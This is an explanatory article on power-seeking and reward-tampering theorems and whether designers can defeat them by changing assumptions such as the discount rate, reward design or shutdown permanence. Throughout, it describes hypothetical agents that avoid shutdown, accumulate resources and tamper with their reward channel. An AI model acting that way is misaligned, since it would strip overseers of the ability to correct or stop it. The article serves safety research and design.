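# Using the assumptions behind power-seeking and reward-tampering results to design safer AI

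## What do the results say, and what is the design reply?

Several theoretical results in artificial intelligence show that, under stated assumptions, a very capable agent that pursues its objective well tends to gain power over its surroundings, avoid shutdown, or interfere with the process that supplies its reward. People usually read these results as warnings. Some researchers also treat the assumptions as things a designer can change. If a proof needs a far-sighted agent, for example, a designer could build a short-sighted one. An assumption that a designer could make false is a lever. People disagree about how much safety the levers provide and whether developers would accept the loss of capability.

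### Agents, rewards and horizons

A robot vacuum cleaner is an agent, meaning a system that chooses actions in pursuit of an objective. It is always in some state, such as being in the hall with half its battery left. When it takes an action, such as driving forward or returning to its dock, it moves to another state, which depends partly on chance because something may block its way. A Markov decision process, or MDP, models this with a set of states, a set of actions, and the chances of moving from one state to another under each action. Those chances depend only on the present state and action, not on how the robot got there. The reward is a number the robot receives at each step, perhaps 1 for every patch of dirt it picks up. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state, and it is optimal if no other policy earns more reward. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine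 learning that uses these terms, the agent usually does not know at first which actions bring reward and has to find out by trying them.

The score must also reflect how much a patch of dirt now is worth compared with one the robot could reach later. The usual method is to multiply a reward by a discount rate γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1, once for each step of delay. At γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away is worth 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, times as much as the same reward now. At γ = 0.99 the figure is about 0.90, and at γ = 0.5 it is about 0.001.

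Suppose the battery lasts for only one errand, and the robot can either clean a single patch on the spot or drive ten steps to a heap of five. With γ = 0.9, the heap is worth 5 × 0.35, or about 1.7, so the robot drives to it. With γ = 0.5, the heap is worth about 0.005, so the robot stays where it is. The reward for dirt is the same in both cases, but the horizon is different. The horizon is how far ahead the makers count consequences when they optimise the agent. An agent is myopic if its makers optimise it only for immediate or near-term reward.

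### Two families of results

One family of results concerns agents with almost any goal. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued informally in 2012 that certain things help with a wide range of goals, so many intelligent agents would probably pursue them. Turner, Smith and colleagues gave the idea a mathematical form in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019).

For example, suppose the vacuum cleaner can spend the rest of its working life in one of four places: three rooms, and an "off" state that it can never leave. Four different rewards can be assigned to these places in 24 ways. A robot optimised for the long run goes to the place with the highest reward, which is a room in 18 of the 24 cases and "off" in only six, simply because three of the four places are rooms.

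Turner and colleagues proved general results known as power-seeking theorems. In environments with certain symmetries, most ways of assigning rewards to states make it optimal to keep options open, and agents that maximise long-run average reward tend to avoid shutdown. They also conjectured, but did not prove, that when the discount factor γ is close to 1, optimal policies tend to accumulate resources at the expense of any other agents.

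The other family concerns an agent that has to learn what its reward depends on. In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) suppose that the designers own a magic box. It displays a number from 0 to 1, and the better the state of the world, the higher the number. The designers point a camera at the box, and the agent receives the number the camera sees as its reward. Everything in the agent's experience then fits two explanations: reward follows the number on the box, or it follows the number the camera sees. An agent that plans well will test the two if doing so takes little effort, for instance by putting a piece of paper with a different number between the box and the camera. The reward then matches the paper, so the agent has reason to control what the camera sees and to stop people from taking the paper away.

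In *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, an article for The Conversation, Cohen and Marcus Hutter conclude from this that a sufficiently advanced agent would compete with humanity for all the available energy, because using more energy could always make the camera a little safer.

The reward channel is the path from the box through the camera to the agent. Reward tampering is interfering with that path instead of doing the task, and a tampering result is an argument or proof that an agent has reason to do this. Tampering is one form of reward hacking, which means getting high reward through behaviour the designer did not want. A vacuum cleaner that tips its dust back onto the carpet and collects it again is hacking its reward, but it would be tampering only if it interfered with the reward channel, for example by taping a scrap of fluff over its dirt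 sensor.

### The reply as an argument

The design reply to both families is short. The result needs assumption A. Designers control A. So designers can avoid the result.

Michael Cohen, the tampering paper's lead author, asked whether technical researchers could "design versions of advanced artificial agents that avoid the assumptions of the paper". He was quoted in *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, a University of Oxford news article about the work. In the article in The Conversation, the question becomes a request that researchers try.

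In the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen discussed the assumption that an advanced agent will plan rationally under uncertainty, and so will run the test with the paper when the test is worth running. He cautioned that this need not be true, and said he had already designed an agent for which it fails. So a designer can make at least one of the assumptions false, in theory. But Cohen thought that without a special attempt to avoid it, normal progress in reinforcement learning would probably produce agents that satisfy this assumption.

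Cohen and colleagues also discuss five existing approaches that might avoid the problem, together with their biggest concerns about each:

- myopia;
- imitation learning, in which the agent copies human behaviour;
- quantilization, in which it samples at random from the best-scoring fraction of a trusted set of actions;
- risk aversion;
- inverse reinforcement learning, in which it infers the goal from what people do.

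*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) similarly examines when an agent has reason to tamper and which design principles remove that reason. *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering* (Everitt, Kumar and Hutter) presents the method as attractive because, with a clear principle and a crisp account of the problem it solves, "we don't have to guess which agents are safe". The method can also be applied to safeguards. *RL, but don’t do anything I wouldn’t do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) shows that the common safeguard of keeping an agent close to a trusted policy becomes unreliable for advanced agents when a learned prediction stands in for that policy, and it proposes a replacement.

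Turner and colleagues describe what they proved as sufficient conditions. Removing one means the proof no longer applies, but the conclusion may still be true for another reason. For example, a vacuum cleaner that plans only one step ahead has no long-run incentive to stay on, but it would still avoid the off switch if its maker rewarded it for every second the motor runs.

The premise that designers control A is also truer of some assumptions than others. Designers can set the discount rate in the training code. They have little control over whether the world contains irreversible choices, and Turner and colleagues expect their theorems to apply often when it does.

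### The critic's version

David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, examines the same assumptions in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), but concludes that the theorems only weakly support the claim that AI agents are likely to seek enough power to disempower humanity permanently. Two of the paper's five challenges to the theorems are directly relevant to design.

The "designer neutrality" objection is that the theorems assume almost nothing about the people who build the agent. The proof by Turner and colleagues takes any reward function and counts how many rearrangements of it would favour power, but designers don't choose reward functions at random. People want to know what is likely given the choices designers will make. Thorstad argues that a theorem that leaves out those choices shows at most that designers should use some judgment. Choosing a good reward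 function may be hard, but that needs a separate argument.

Turner and colleagues anticipated this objection. They grant that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but answer that it may still be hard to find one that does not encourage harmful power-seeking. Both sides accept the mathematics but disagree about how hard such a reward function is to find.

The number of bad targets does not determine how likely an agent is to pursue one. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, imagines a person who can either help an old lady across the street or rob her. Adding blackmail and murder to the options increases the number of value systems that favour a crime, but barely changes the chance that this person commits one. That seems right as far as it goes. The 18 orderings out of 24 give a probability of three quarters only if each ordering is equally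 likely to be picked.

It is weaker against the tampering result. In The Conversation, Cohen and Hutter stress that their agent's failure is not caused by evil or foolish operators giving it the wrong rewards. They assume that the magic box perfectly measures what the designers want. The problem comes from the channel that delivers the reward to the agent, and a well-meaning designer who trains an agent on observed reward needs such a channel too.

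"Threat durability" is the requirement that a modelled danger survive easy repairs before it counts as a serious risk. Thorstad first applies it to a 2015 model by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares, in which an agent moves resources between regions of a universe according to the weight it gives each region. The agent strips the region where humans live if the resources score higher elsewhere. The weights come from outside the model, presumably from designers, who could make the human region's weight large. They could also make the agent risk-averse, cap its utility, or have it estimate the probability that people would judge an act non-catastrophic and ignore any act for which that probability is below a threshold.

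The proposed repair for the shutdown theorem replaces the single off state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep. The agent can move between any two of these states in one step, but it can't leave the network. For the vacuum cleaner, that might mean a hundred ways of being off and three of being on. The same counting argument that favoured the rooms would then favour Dreamland about 97 times in 100.

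Thorstad presents a dilemma. If counting states is a sound way to predict an agent's behaviour, designers have an easy way to retire the agent. But a sophisticated agent might notice that a hundred ways of counting sheep are much the same, and value them alike. The number of states would then not predict its behaviour, and the argument that it would avoid the off switch would fail.

Thorstad is quite sympathetic to the second answer, which makes Dreamland useful as a criticism but not as a design, since giving a real system's off switch more labels is unlikely to make the system safer. An engineer could more plausibly attempt the repairs to the 2015 model, although most of the difficulty in the last repair is in the estimation.

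### One assumption, two uses

Cohen and Thorstad can both accept that an agent tends to seek power or to tamper if certain assumptions hold. Thorstad adds that the assumptions may well be false of the systems people will actually build, and concludes that the theorem is weak evidence of danger. For Cohen, people can make the assumptions false, so designers can use the theorem to decide what to change. These positions are compatible, since Thorstad is judging how likely the assumptions are to hold and Cohen is planning how to deal with them.

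A simple fix makes a threat small only if the fix works outside the model and someone applies it. So when critics cite threat durability as a reason for calm, they depend on engineering that designers still have to do.

The two differ over whether safer designs are worth the performance they lose. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) argues that the leading arguments about shutdown need substantial further assumptions, and that designs built in answer to them carry a high "safety tax", meaning lost performance. For example, an agent with no preference about how long it runs gives up gains that only a longer run would bring. If the assumptions seldom hold in practice, developers who accept that loss are guarding against something that usually would not have happened. If the assumptions hold unless someone works to break them, as Cohen expects of rational planning, the loss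 may be worth accepting. Designers choosing between safeguards therefore need to know whether each assumption is likely to hold in practice.

### Three levers and a question of use

Designers have most often discussed limiting how far ahead an agent plans, bounding its goal, and restricting its access to the reward channel. A vacuum cleaner that plans only one minute ahead gains nothing from guarding the socket it will need next week. One that aims to get the floor 95 per cent clean and then stop seems to have less use for extra power than one that collects as much dirt as it can.

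*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) compares the agent to a bear that a human trains by handing it fish. The designer can look for better ways to keep the agent from seizing control of its reward, like a better lock on the bear's cage, or can try not to train an agent that would intend to seize control.

Manufacturers may not use these levers voluntarily, since they would probably rather sell the vacuum cleaner that plans the whole week. Cohen put his question to policymakers as well as researchers, and in The Conversation he and Hutter suggested a ban on any agent that combines long-term planning with heavy computing power and operates among people.

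## Which assumptions do the power-seeking theorems need?

Shortening an agent's horizon prevents a theorem from applying only if the theorem assumes a long horizon. Only some of the power-seeking theorems that Turner and colleagues proved make that assumption. The rest hold at every discount rate from 0 to 1 but need an environment with an unusually regular structure. All of the theorems concern agents that act optimally and rely on a way of counting goals that a designer has no reason to follow.

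### Visits and power

Suppose the vacuum cleaner stands at a fork. One way leads to an off state that it can never leave. The other leads to a hall, from which it must enter one of three rooms and stay there for good. Turner and colleagues illustrate their definitions with different layouts, but the definitions apply directly to this one.

A policy's visit distribution lists the total time the agent spends in each state, with a visit t steps from now counting as γᵗ. The totals add up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ = 0.9. A robot that turns off spends 1 unit at the fork and 9 in the off state. A robot that settles in the kitchen spends 1 at the fork, 0.9 in the hall and 8.1 in the kitchen. The policy's value is the sum of each state's total times its reward. The set of visit distributions available from a state therefore gives a precise definition of the agent's options there.

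The theorems don't need to cover policies that no reward function makes strictly best. For example, if the robot could stay in either of two rooms, moving back and forth between them is never strictly best, because staying in the better room yields at least as much reward.

Turner and colleagues understand power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. Their measure, which they write as POWER, averages over many possible reward functions the best value that the agent could attain from a state:

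POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average of [V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here V*(s, γ) is the value of the best policy starting from state s, and R(s) is the reward for s itself. Subtracting R(s) excludes the reward for the agent's current state, which it can no longer affect. The factor in front converts the total to a per-step figure, which keeps it from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

Suppose each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. The robot has no choices in the off state, so POWER there is the average draw, 1/2. In the hall it can pick the best of three rooms, so POWER there is the average of the highest of three draws, 3/4. Neither value depends on the discount rate. An action seeks more power than another if it leads to states with more POWER, so heading for the hall seeks more power than turning off, even for a robot that optimizes only for its next step.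 Whether the robot would head for the hall does depend on how far ahead it plans.

### What "most" means

POWER also depends on which reward functions go into the average. If the only one pays 1 in the off state and nothing elsewhere, the off state has the most POWER of all, as Turner and colleagues point out. To say something about goals in general, they take a reward function and shuffle it, so that the same numbers go to different states. A claim holds for "most" reward functions if, whichever one they start from, at least as many shuffles favour the claim as oppose it. They compare this to a vote. (The formal definition shuffles probability distributions over reward functions, and a single known reward function is a special case.)

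This definition of "most" is weaker than the everyday one. An even split satisfies it, and shuffles that leave the agent indifferent count for neither side. Each theorem has a second part that rules out the reverse claim under a further condition. That guarantees a clear majority for some starting points, but not for all. The definition also counts every shuffle equally, although Turner and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that some may be more likely than others in practice.

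The proofs work by swapping rewards between states. Suppose a robot can turn left or right, and every course it could take on the left has a counterpart on the right that visits matching states at the same steps. The right also has an extra course of its own. If a reward function makes left strictly better, swapping the rewards of the matching states makes right strictly better, because the rewards that favoured left are now on the right. When a reward function's values are shuffled among the states in every possible way, the swap pairs each shuffle that favours left with its own shuffle that favours right, so at least as many shuffles favour right as favour left.

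### Results that hold at any horizon

That argument holds at any discount rate, because the counterparts match step by step. Proposition 6.6 uses it to show that if one state's options contain a copy of another's, the first state has at least as much POWER for most reward functions, for every γ from 0 to 1. Proposition 6.9 uses the same argument to show that an action that keeps strictly more options open tends to seek power and to be optimal. For example, Turner and colleagues suggest that a robot crossing a room that contains a vase would tend not to break the vase straight away, since breaking it leaves fewer options.

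The match has to be exact, though, and in the fork example it isn't. Turning off at γ = 0.9 puts 9 units of time on a single state. No route through the hall does that, because the hall takes 0.9 and leaves only 8.1 for the room. The robot must also be able to reach the states on either branch only by choosing that branch at the fork. Otherwise, swapping their rewards would change the value of other routes too. Turner and colleagues describe such symmetries as hard to satisfy.

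Proposition 6.9 would apply to the fork at every discount rate if the layout were changed slightly to let the robot stay in the hall indefinitely. Staying in the hall would then match staying off, step for step, and the rooms would be extra options.

### Results that need a long horizon

The results about shutdown require less symmetry but assume an agent that maximises its long-run average reward, which Turner and colleagues treat as the case γ = 1. Temporary rewards don't affect this average, so it matters which room the robot ends up in but not how long it spends in the hall.

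Theorem 6.13 therefore compares the long-run patterns that an agent could settle into, without requiring the routes to match. If one set of patterns contains a copy of another, and the two sets share no states with the remaining patterns, the agent tends to end up in the larger set. Corollary 6.14 applies this to single states. If an agent could settle permanently in several different states, then for most reward functions it does not settle in any given one. It may still pass through that state, as a robot may cross the middle of a room even though it tends not to idle there forever. But an agent cannot leave a permanent off state, so to end up elsewhere it has to avoid that state altogether.

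Turner and colleagues illustrate this with Pac-Man. In their example, turning left gets the player killed by a ghost, and the game then stays on the "game over" screen permanently. The other directions lead to thousands of possible long-run patterns. For an agent that maximizes average reward, not turning left is therefore optimal under most reward functions, including ones that look nothing like the game's real score. *Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence*, a blog post, corrected an earlier reading of the theory after Rohin Shah and Vanessa Kosoy found a problem with it. According to the post, the claim that most agents stay alive in Pac-Man similarly holds "only in the limit of farsightedness".

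Real training usually uses a discount rate γ below 1, perhaps 0.99. The proofs only partly extend to agents trained this way. POWER changes continuously with γ, so an action that seeks strictly more POWER at γ = 1 also does so at discount rates close enough to 1. Turner and colleagues do not prove the same for which actions are optimal, and leave that to future work.

The gap matters because the optimal action can be one that gains less POWER. In the blog post's example, someone can go to college and then choose between two careers, or first go to a trade school that leads to a third. College is still available afterwards, so starting at trade school keeps all three careers open. But if each career is equally likely to be the person's favourite, going straight to college is best two times out of three. In the paper's version of this layout, the option with more POWER has 3/4, against 2/3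 for the other, but is optimal for only a third of randomly drawn rewards.

The shutdown result assumes a long horizon, but the option-keeping result does not. Anyone who cites "the power-seeking theorem" as proof that far-sightedness does or doesn't cause the problem needs to say which result they mean.

### The fork in numbers

The fork is simple enough to work out at every discount rate. In per-step terms, turning off is worth the reward for the off state. Heading for the hall is worth (1 − γ) times the reward for the hall plus γ times the reward for the best room. The off state's reward is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1, so the chance that it falls below a given number in that range is that number. The chance that avoiding shutdown is optimal is therefore the average value of heading for the hall. With n rooms, this is

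(1 − γ)/2 + γ × n/(n + 1)

The table gives the result for three rooms, with and without the option of staying in the hall. If the robot can stay in the hall, the hall acts as a fourth room, and n/(n + 1) becomes (n + 1)/(n + 2).

| Discount rate γ | Robot must leave the hall | Robot may stay in the hall |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.625 | 0.65 |
| 0.9 | 0.725 | 0.77 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.80 |

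The tendency weakens steadily as the horizon shortens, and disappears at γ = 0. This is true even in the right-hand column, where Proposition 6.9 applies at every discount rate. At γ = 0, the proposition guarantees only that shutdown has no advantage, and an even split satisfies that condition.

A short horizon also limits how much extra options can raise the chance that avoiding shutdown is optimal. With a million rooms and γ = 1, that chance is close to 1. At γ = 0.5 it stays below 0.75 however many rooms there are, and at γ = 0.1 it stays below 0.55.

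Even at γ = 0, avoiding shutdown is optimal for half of the random goals. The robot then considers only the next reward, and the hall gives a higher reward than the off state half of the time. To make the robot accept shutdown more often than that, a designer has to change something other than γ, most obviously the rewards.

The averages in the table don't show how much the strict symmetry contributes. The rewards 0, 0.6, 0.9, 0.99 and 1 can be assigned to the hall, the off state and the three rooms in 120 ways. At γ = 1, 90 of these arrangements favour avoiding shutdown, as expected from the corollary. At γ = 0.5 only 54 do, so a majority favours turning off. These rewards describe a robot that is content in almost every state but strongly dislikes one. Going through the hall exposes it to two states that might be bad, and at γ = 0.5 the hall counts for half of the value. If the robot may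 stay in the hall, the count rises to 60, the lowest that Proposition 6.9 allows.

A change to the reward function can also reverse the effect of lowering γ, which the table doesn't show. Suppose the robot gets a reward of 1 in the kitchen, 0.6 in the off state and 0 everywhere else. At γ = 0.9, heading for the kitchen is worth 0.9 per step, so the robot avoids the off state. At γ = 0.5, it is worth only 0.5, so the robot turns off. But if the designer adds a reward of 0.4 for being in the hall, perhaps to encourage the robot to leave its dock, the value of heading for the kitchen rises to 0.7 and the robot avoids the off state again.

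Turner and colleagues prove that, for any reward function and any two discount rates strictly between 0 and 1, there is a second reward function whose optimal policies at the second rate are exactly those of the original at the first. A designer who shortens a robot's planning horizon and then adjusts the rewards until it does its job well could therefore restore the old behaviour without meaning to.

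The discount rate is also different from planning depth, which is how far ahead an agent can work out its plans, a distinction raised in the discussion below *Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence*. An agent with γ near 1 that can compute only a few steps ahead still cares about the distant future. It cannot yet tell which options it will need, so gaining power is a good rule of thumb. Reducing planning depth without lowering γ could therefore leave the incentive to seek power in place.

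### Where the goals come from

The figures for the fork assume that each state's reward is drawn independently. Suppose instead that the robot values all floors equally, so the three rooms always give the same reward. The three rooms then count as one, and the formula gives exactly 1/2 at every discount rate, including γ = 1. The number of rooms matters only to the extent that the robot values them differently. Thorstad's Dreamland objection relies on the same point.

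Turner and colleagues do not need independence for their proofs. Their results hold for any starting distribution, including a single known reward function. But they then count every permutation of its rewards among the states equally. If a reward function gives the same reward in all three rooms and something different in the hall and the off state, most of the permutations they count break that pattern.

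Thorstad questions whether such a vote could predict any agent's behaviour. An agent with a given reward function pursues that function, regardless of what it would have done under a shuffled one. The vote is relevant to behaviour only if the designers or the environment could easily have produced an agent with shuffled rewards, and the objection about designer neutrality applies to this condition.

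In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow accepts for the sake of argument that a superintelligent agent's desires are random, and asks what would follow. Gallow calls the agent Sia and assigns a degree of satisfaction to every way the world might turn out. These degrees all have the same expected value, are spread symmetrically around it, and are independent of one another. For any two acts in a one-off decision, Sia is then equally likely to prefer either.

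This is consistent with the figure of 0.75 for the fork. Going to the kitchen and turning off are each one complete plan, and under random rewards each beats the other equally often, at every discount rate. Heading for the hall is the start of three complete plans, so it is the right first step if any of the three beats turning off.

Gallow finds the same bias in a game in which Sia can take each day's prize or wait for the next day's. If Sia commits to a whole plan on the first day, it will probably wait, because all but one of the plans begin by waiting. It will also probably wait if it reconsiders every day, because it compares that day's prize with the best of all the later ones.

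This bias towards having more choices later does not always favour survival. In another of Gallow's cases, Sia can take a safe option that ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death. Each time Sia survives, it faces the same choice again. Random desires favour pulling the trigger because it leads to far more possible plans. The bias favours survival at the fork because the off state is a dead end and nothing on the other branch can destroy the robot, but a real environment may not be like that.

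Gallow also finds a bias towards acts that leave less to chance. When desires follow a normal distribution, the spread of an act's expected utility is proportional to the square root of the sum of its squared outcome probabilities. That square root is 1 for an act with one certain outcome and about 0.71 for a coin toss between two outcomes. The certain act is therefore more likely to be very good or very bad, which makes it more likely to be the best of three or more acts. In one of Gallow's examples, three acts that differ only in how much they leave to chance have chances of about 38, 33 and 29 per cent of being the best.

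A similar effect can make shutdown the best plan at the fork. At γ = 0.5, turning off puts all of the later weight on one state, while each other plan splits it between the hall and a room. Turning off is therefore the best of the four plans 37.5 per cent of the time, compared with about 21 per cent for each room.

Turner and colleagues attach rewards to states, which limits what a goal can be about. Gallow prefers what he calls grand-world decisions, in which an agent may also care about which act caused an outcome. An agent that loves calculating the digits of π might not want to stop to disempower humanity, even if doing so would give it more digits later. In grand-world decisions, infinitely many desires make any given act the best one. With random desires, each of three available acts has at least a 25 per cent chance of being chosen. This is encouraging for designers because it means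 that suitable goals exist for any behaviour they want, although it doesn't help them find those goals.

### When power cannot rank the options

The theorems also need the options to be comparable. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) tests this without using discounted rewards. Tarsney's agent moves through a finite tree of choices and chance events and cares only about the final outcome, so it is far-sighted by construction. Its utilities are random only in the sense that any reassignment of them to different outcomes is equally likely, no utility function is ruled out in advance, and the agent almost certainly prefers some outcomes to others.

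On this account, an agent has more power if it can bring about a wider range of probability distributions over outcomes. A random agent is more likely to choose one position over another if the first offers everything the second does and more. If the first position's range is wider in every direction, as it might be after a gain in money, energy or computing power, the agent is practically certain to choose that position and would accept at least a small risk to reach it.

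Survival roughly fits the weaker pattern. A surviving agent can act or choose to do nothing, and doing nothing would, with some idealisation, have the same result as being destroyed. This argument for avoiding shutdown is simpler than counting end states, but it assumes that the agent places no intrinsic value on whether it is running.

Tarsney accepts that these conditions are very demanding, because real choices nearly always rule out some outcomes while making others possible. He therefore looks for a wider notion of power that, much like shuffling, does not depend on which particular outcomes are within reach. Some versions still work, but no ranking that compares every possible pair of positions can predict what random agents prefer.

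The proof compares a veto with a boost. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. The veto rules out one outcome of the agent's choice and gives each of the others a probability of 1/3. The boost raises one outcome of its choice to a probability of 1/2 and leaves 1/6 for each of the others. An agent that Tarsney calls "easy to please" is happy with every outcome except one, so it prefers the veto, which gives it an expected utility of 1 rather than 5/6. A "hard to please" agent wants only one outcome, so it prefers the boost, which gives it 1/2 rather than 1/3. We therefore can't predict which position an agent will seek without knowing which kind of agent it is.

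The robot that was satisfied almost anywhere is easy to please in this sense, and at γ = 0.5 most of its shuffles favoured the off state. This suggests that the prediction depends on a goal's shape as well as its content.

Tarsney makes an exception for agents that could gain absolute or nearly absolute power. The distinction between vetoes and boosts doesn't matter for an agent that can bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. An agent with almost any goal then has reason to seek such power, unless it already expects to do very well without it or would have to give up too much to get it. Tarsney thinks the general tendency to seek power may predict relatively little in a world with many competing actors, where even the strongest can't hope for that much control.

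Power in this sense also need not come at anyone's expense. If several friends would each accept whatever pizza toppings another suggested, each of them has absolute power over the pizza. Conflict arises when they want different things and will not defer. Turner and colleagues say they do not yet formally understand when an agent that seeks POWER would disempower others, so concluding that an agent that keeps its options open will harm people requires a further assumption.

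### What designers can change

The discount rate is the easiest of these assumptions to change. If it is lowered, the shutdown result no longer applies to the agent, but the option-keeping result still applies wherever the environment has the right symmetry.

Designers can also choose the rewards, so the shuffles no longer count equally. If the off state always has a reward of 0.9 and the three rooms still have random rewards, a fully far-sighted robot avoids shutdown only when some room's reward is above 0.9, which happens about 27 per cent of the time, down from 75 per cent. Raising the off state's reward to 0.97 lowers this to about 9 per cent. The calculation assumes that the designer knows the scale of the rooms' rewards and that the robot ends up pursuing what the reward describes.

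Rewards can depend on what the agent does as well as where it ends up. Tarsney notes that an agent might be averse to seeking power. Someone who knows nothing about the agent's goals should think an attraction to power is just as likely, so this possibility barely affects predictions about agents with random goals. But a designer can try to instil the aversion.

Designers can also partly choose whether shutdown is permanent. Corollary 6.14 applies to the off state because the robot never leaves it. If the operators routinely switch the robot back on with the same goals, it only passes through the off state, as it does the hall, and the corollary no longer implies that the robot will avoid being switched off. This helps only with pauses, and people would also want to be able to retire or retrain a system that had gone wrong.

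No real agent is fully optimal, but relying on that is a poor way to make AI safer. Turner and colleagues expect their main conclusions to carry over to capable learned policies, though they have not proved it. In one of their examples, a state has an astronomical number of actions, only two of which lead anywhere special. An agent that hasn't found those two does better by going somewhere with fewer but more obvious options, and its preference changes as it learns. A designer who relied on such ignorance would lose the protection as the agent improved. Turner and Prasad Tadepalli later extended the argument to suboptimal agents, and Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar studied trained agents.

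The remaining assumptions mostly concern the world outside the agent. The theorems cover environments with finitely many states, all of which the agent can observe, but in most real tasks much is hidden from the agent. Operators can partly control what the agent could gain, for example by limiting its access to money, computing power and other systems. By Tarsney's reasoning, such limits matter most for an agent that might otherwise come close to absolute power.

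## If an assumption is removed, does the danger go with it?

Lowering an agent's discount rate takes the agent outside the scope of the shutdown theorem, but that doesn't show that the agent is safer. A power-seeking theorem has the form "if A, B and C hold, then most goals favour gaining power", and it covers only cases in which all three hold.

Designing an agent so that one of a result's assumptions is false doesn't by itself show that the agent is safe, because the danger could have another cause. Inferring safety from the false assumption alone is a fallacy called denying the antecedent. For example, rain makes a patio wet, but the patio can also be wet on a sunny day if someone left the hose running.

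### What a proof leaves open

The danger can remain when an assumption is removed, as the 2015 model by Benson-Tilsen and Soares shows. Their agent has one definite goal, plans over a limited number of steps and has no off switch to avoid. In the simplest version, as Thorstad presents it, the universe consists of bits. The agent gains a unit of energy by ruining a working bit in one region, and can use it to restore a ruined bit in another.

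Suppose a working bit is worth 1 point per step in the region where people live and 2 points elsewhere. If the agent ruins one of the people's bits at the first step and restores one elsewhere at the second, then over three steps it loses 3 points and gains 4. An agent that looks only three steps ahead therefore takes people's resources. Turner and colleagues' shutdown result doesn't cover this agent, because it applies only to agents that maximise their long-run average reward.

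A designer can show that removing an assumption removes the danger by proving either that no agent seeks power without that assumption or that the altered design is safe.

An agent can avoid shutdown without being far-sighted. Suppose a robot vacuum cleaner gets a reward of 0.6 per step for being off. Its only alternative is to pass through a hall with a reward of 1 and settle in a room with a reward of 0. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the route through the hall is worth 0.1 per step, so the robot turns off. At γ = 0.3, the same route is worth 0.7 per step, so the robot avoids the off switch. Shortening this robot's horizon therefore causes the shutdown avoidance that the designer wanted to prevent.

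Removing an assumption from a proof of danger does not prove safety. That takes a separate proof, which can be quite simple. *No-Free-Lunch theorems are often irrelevant*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on mathematics and AI alignment, discusses the halting problem. No general method can determine whether every computer program will stop, but programmers can still write particular programs that do, for instance by limiting them to a quadrillion steps. The limit guarantees that the program stops, which the absence of an impossibility proof would not. The training method MONA, which optimises one step at a time while an overseer scores each step's future usefulness, also comes with a positive result about incentives.

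The conclusion of a theorem can also differ from the danger people care about. Thorstad calls this "premise shifting". The theorems are about keeping options open or avoiding shutdown, while the worry is that AI will permanently disempower humanity. Thorstad uses this difference to argue that the theorems are weak evidence of danger, but it also means that removing an assumption may not remove the danger. For example, a robot that lets people switch it off can still do a lot of damage before anyone does.

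If Cohen and colleagues are right that every advanced agent that meets their assumptions will tamper with its reward, then an advanced agent that doesn't tamper must break at least one of those assumptions. The power-seeking theorems don't support the same inference, because they describe most shuffles of a reward function but not all. For example, a robot can meet every assumption of the shutdown result and still turn itself off if its maker gives the off state the highest reward.

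### Impossibility proofs in physics

Physicists also have to decide how to respond to no-go theorems, which are proofs that something they want is impossible. Dardashti (2021), in *No-Go Theorems*, follows a series of them from the 1960s. Physicists hoped to combine the symmetries of space and time with "internal" symmetries, which relate different kinds of particle, such as protons and neutrons. In 1964 W. D. McGlinn proved that, under certain assumptions, the two kinds of symmetry could coexist but not interact.

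Other physicists found McGlinn's assumptions too strong and spent three years weakening them, but they did not escape his conclusion. In 1965, Lochlainn O'Raifeartaigh proved a more general theorem that allowed some real combinations of the symmetries mathematically, but none that made physical sense. In 1967, Sidney Coleman and Jeffrey Mandula lifted two more restrictions, though they added some new assumptions, and again found that the symmetries would not combine.

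Coleman and Mandula's proof relied on an assumption they had not listed, that symmetries are represented by a mathematical structure called a Lie algebra. In the early 1970s, three groups working on other problems used a more general structure, without explicitly realising it, and this let them combine the symmetries. Physicists now call the result supersymmetry. None of the groups' original papers mentioned the Coleman–Mandula theorem.

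Dardashti concludes that a no-go theorem doesn't show which assumption physicists should give up, and that at first they should treat it as a "go theorem", a guide to approaches worth exploring. Cohen treats the tampering result similarly. But the physicists who got around the no-go theorem had theories in which the symmetries did combine. A designer who has only found an assumption to break has an approach to explore, and another theorem may apply to the new design, such as one of Elliott Thornley's theorems about shutdown, which start from different assumptions.

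### Three kinds of assumption

Some assumptions are more promising to break than others. Musgrave (1981), in *‘UNREAL ASSUMPTIONS’ IN ECONOMIC THEORY*, sorted economists' assumptions by their purpose: to set aside a factor with a negligible effect, to state where a theory applies, or to make the theory's logic easier to develop. For a designer, it is more useful to ask what happens when an assumption fails. The assumptions behind the power-seeking and tampering results can be sorted by that question into mathematical conveniences, causal conditions and claims about the world.

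Some assumptions, such as a finite number of states, full observability and exact symmetry between options, are mathematical conveniences that make a proof manageable, and a system is not protected when they fail to hold. Suppose a vacuum cleaner choosing between an off state and three rooms has a 2 per cent chance of tangling its brush on the way to any room and staying stuck for good. The corollary about shutdown no longer applies, because it requires at least one state other than off where the robot can be sure to end up. But for a far-sighted robot with random rewards, the chance that avoiding shutdown is optimal falls only from 75 to 74.5 per cent.

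Some assumptions made for convenience are early steps that researchers hope to drop later, such as the assumption that agents act optimally. Mäki (2019) includes this category in a similar classification of idealisations.

The assumption of full observability is harder to classify. A robot that doesn't know it has an off switch has no reason to guard it, so hiding the switch protects people, but only until the robot finds out about it.

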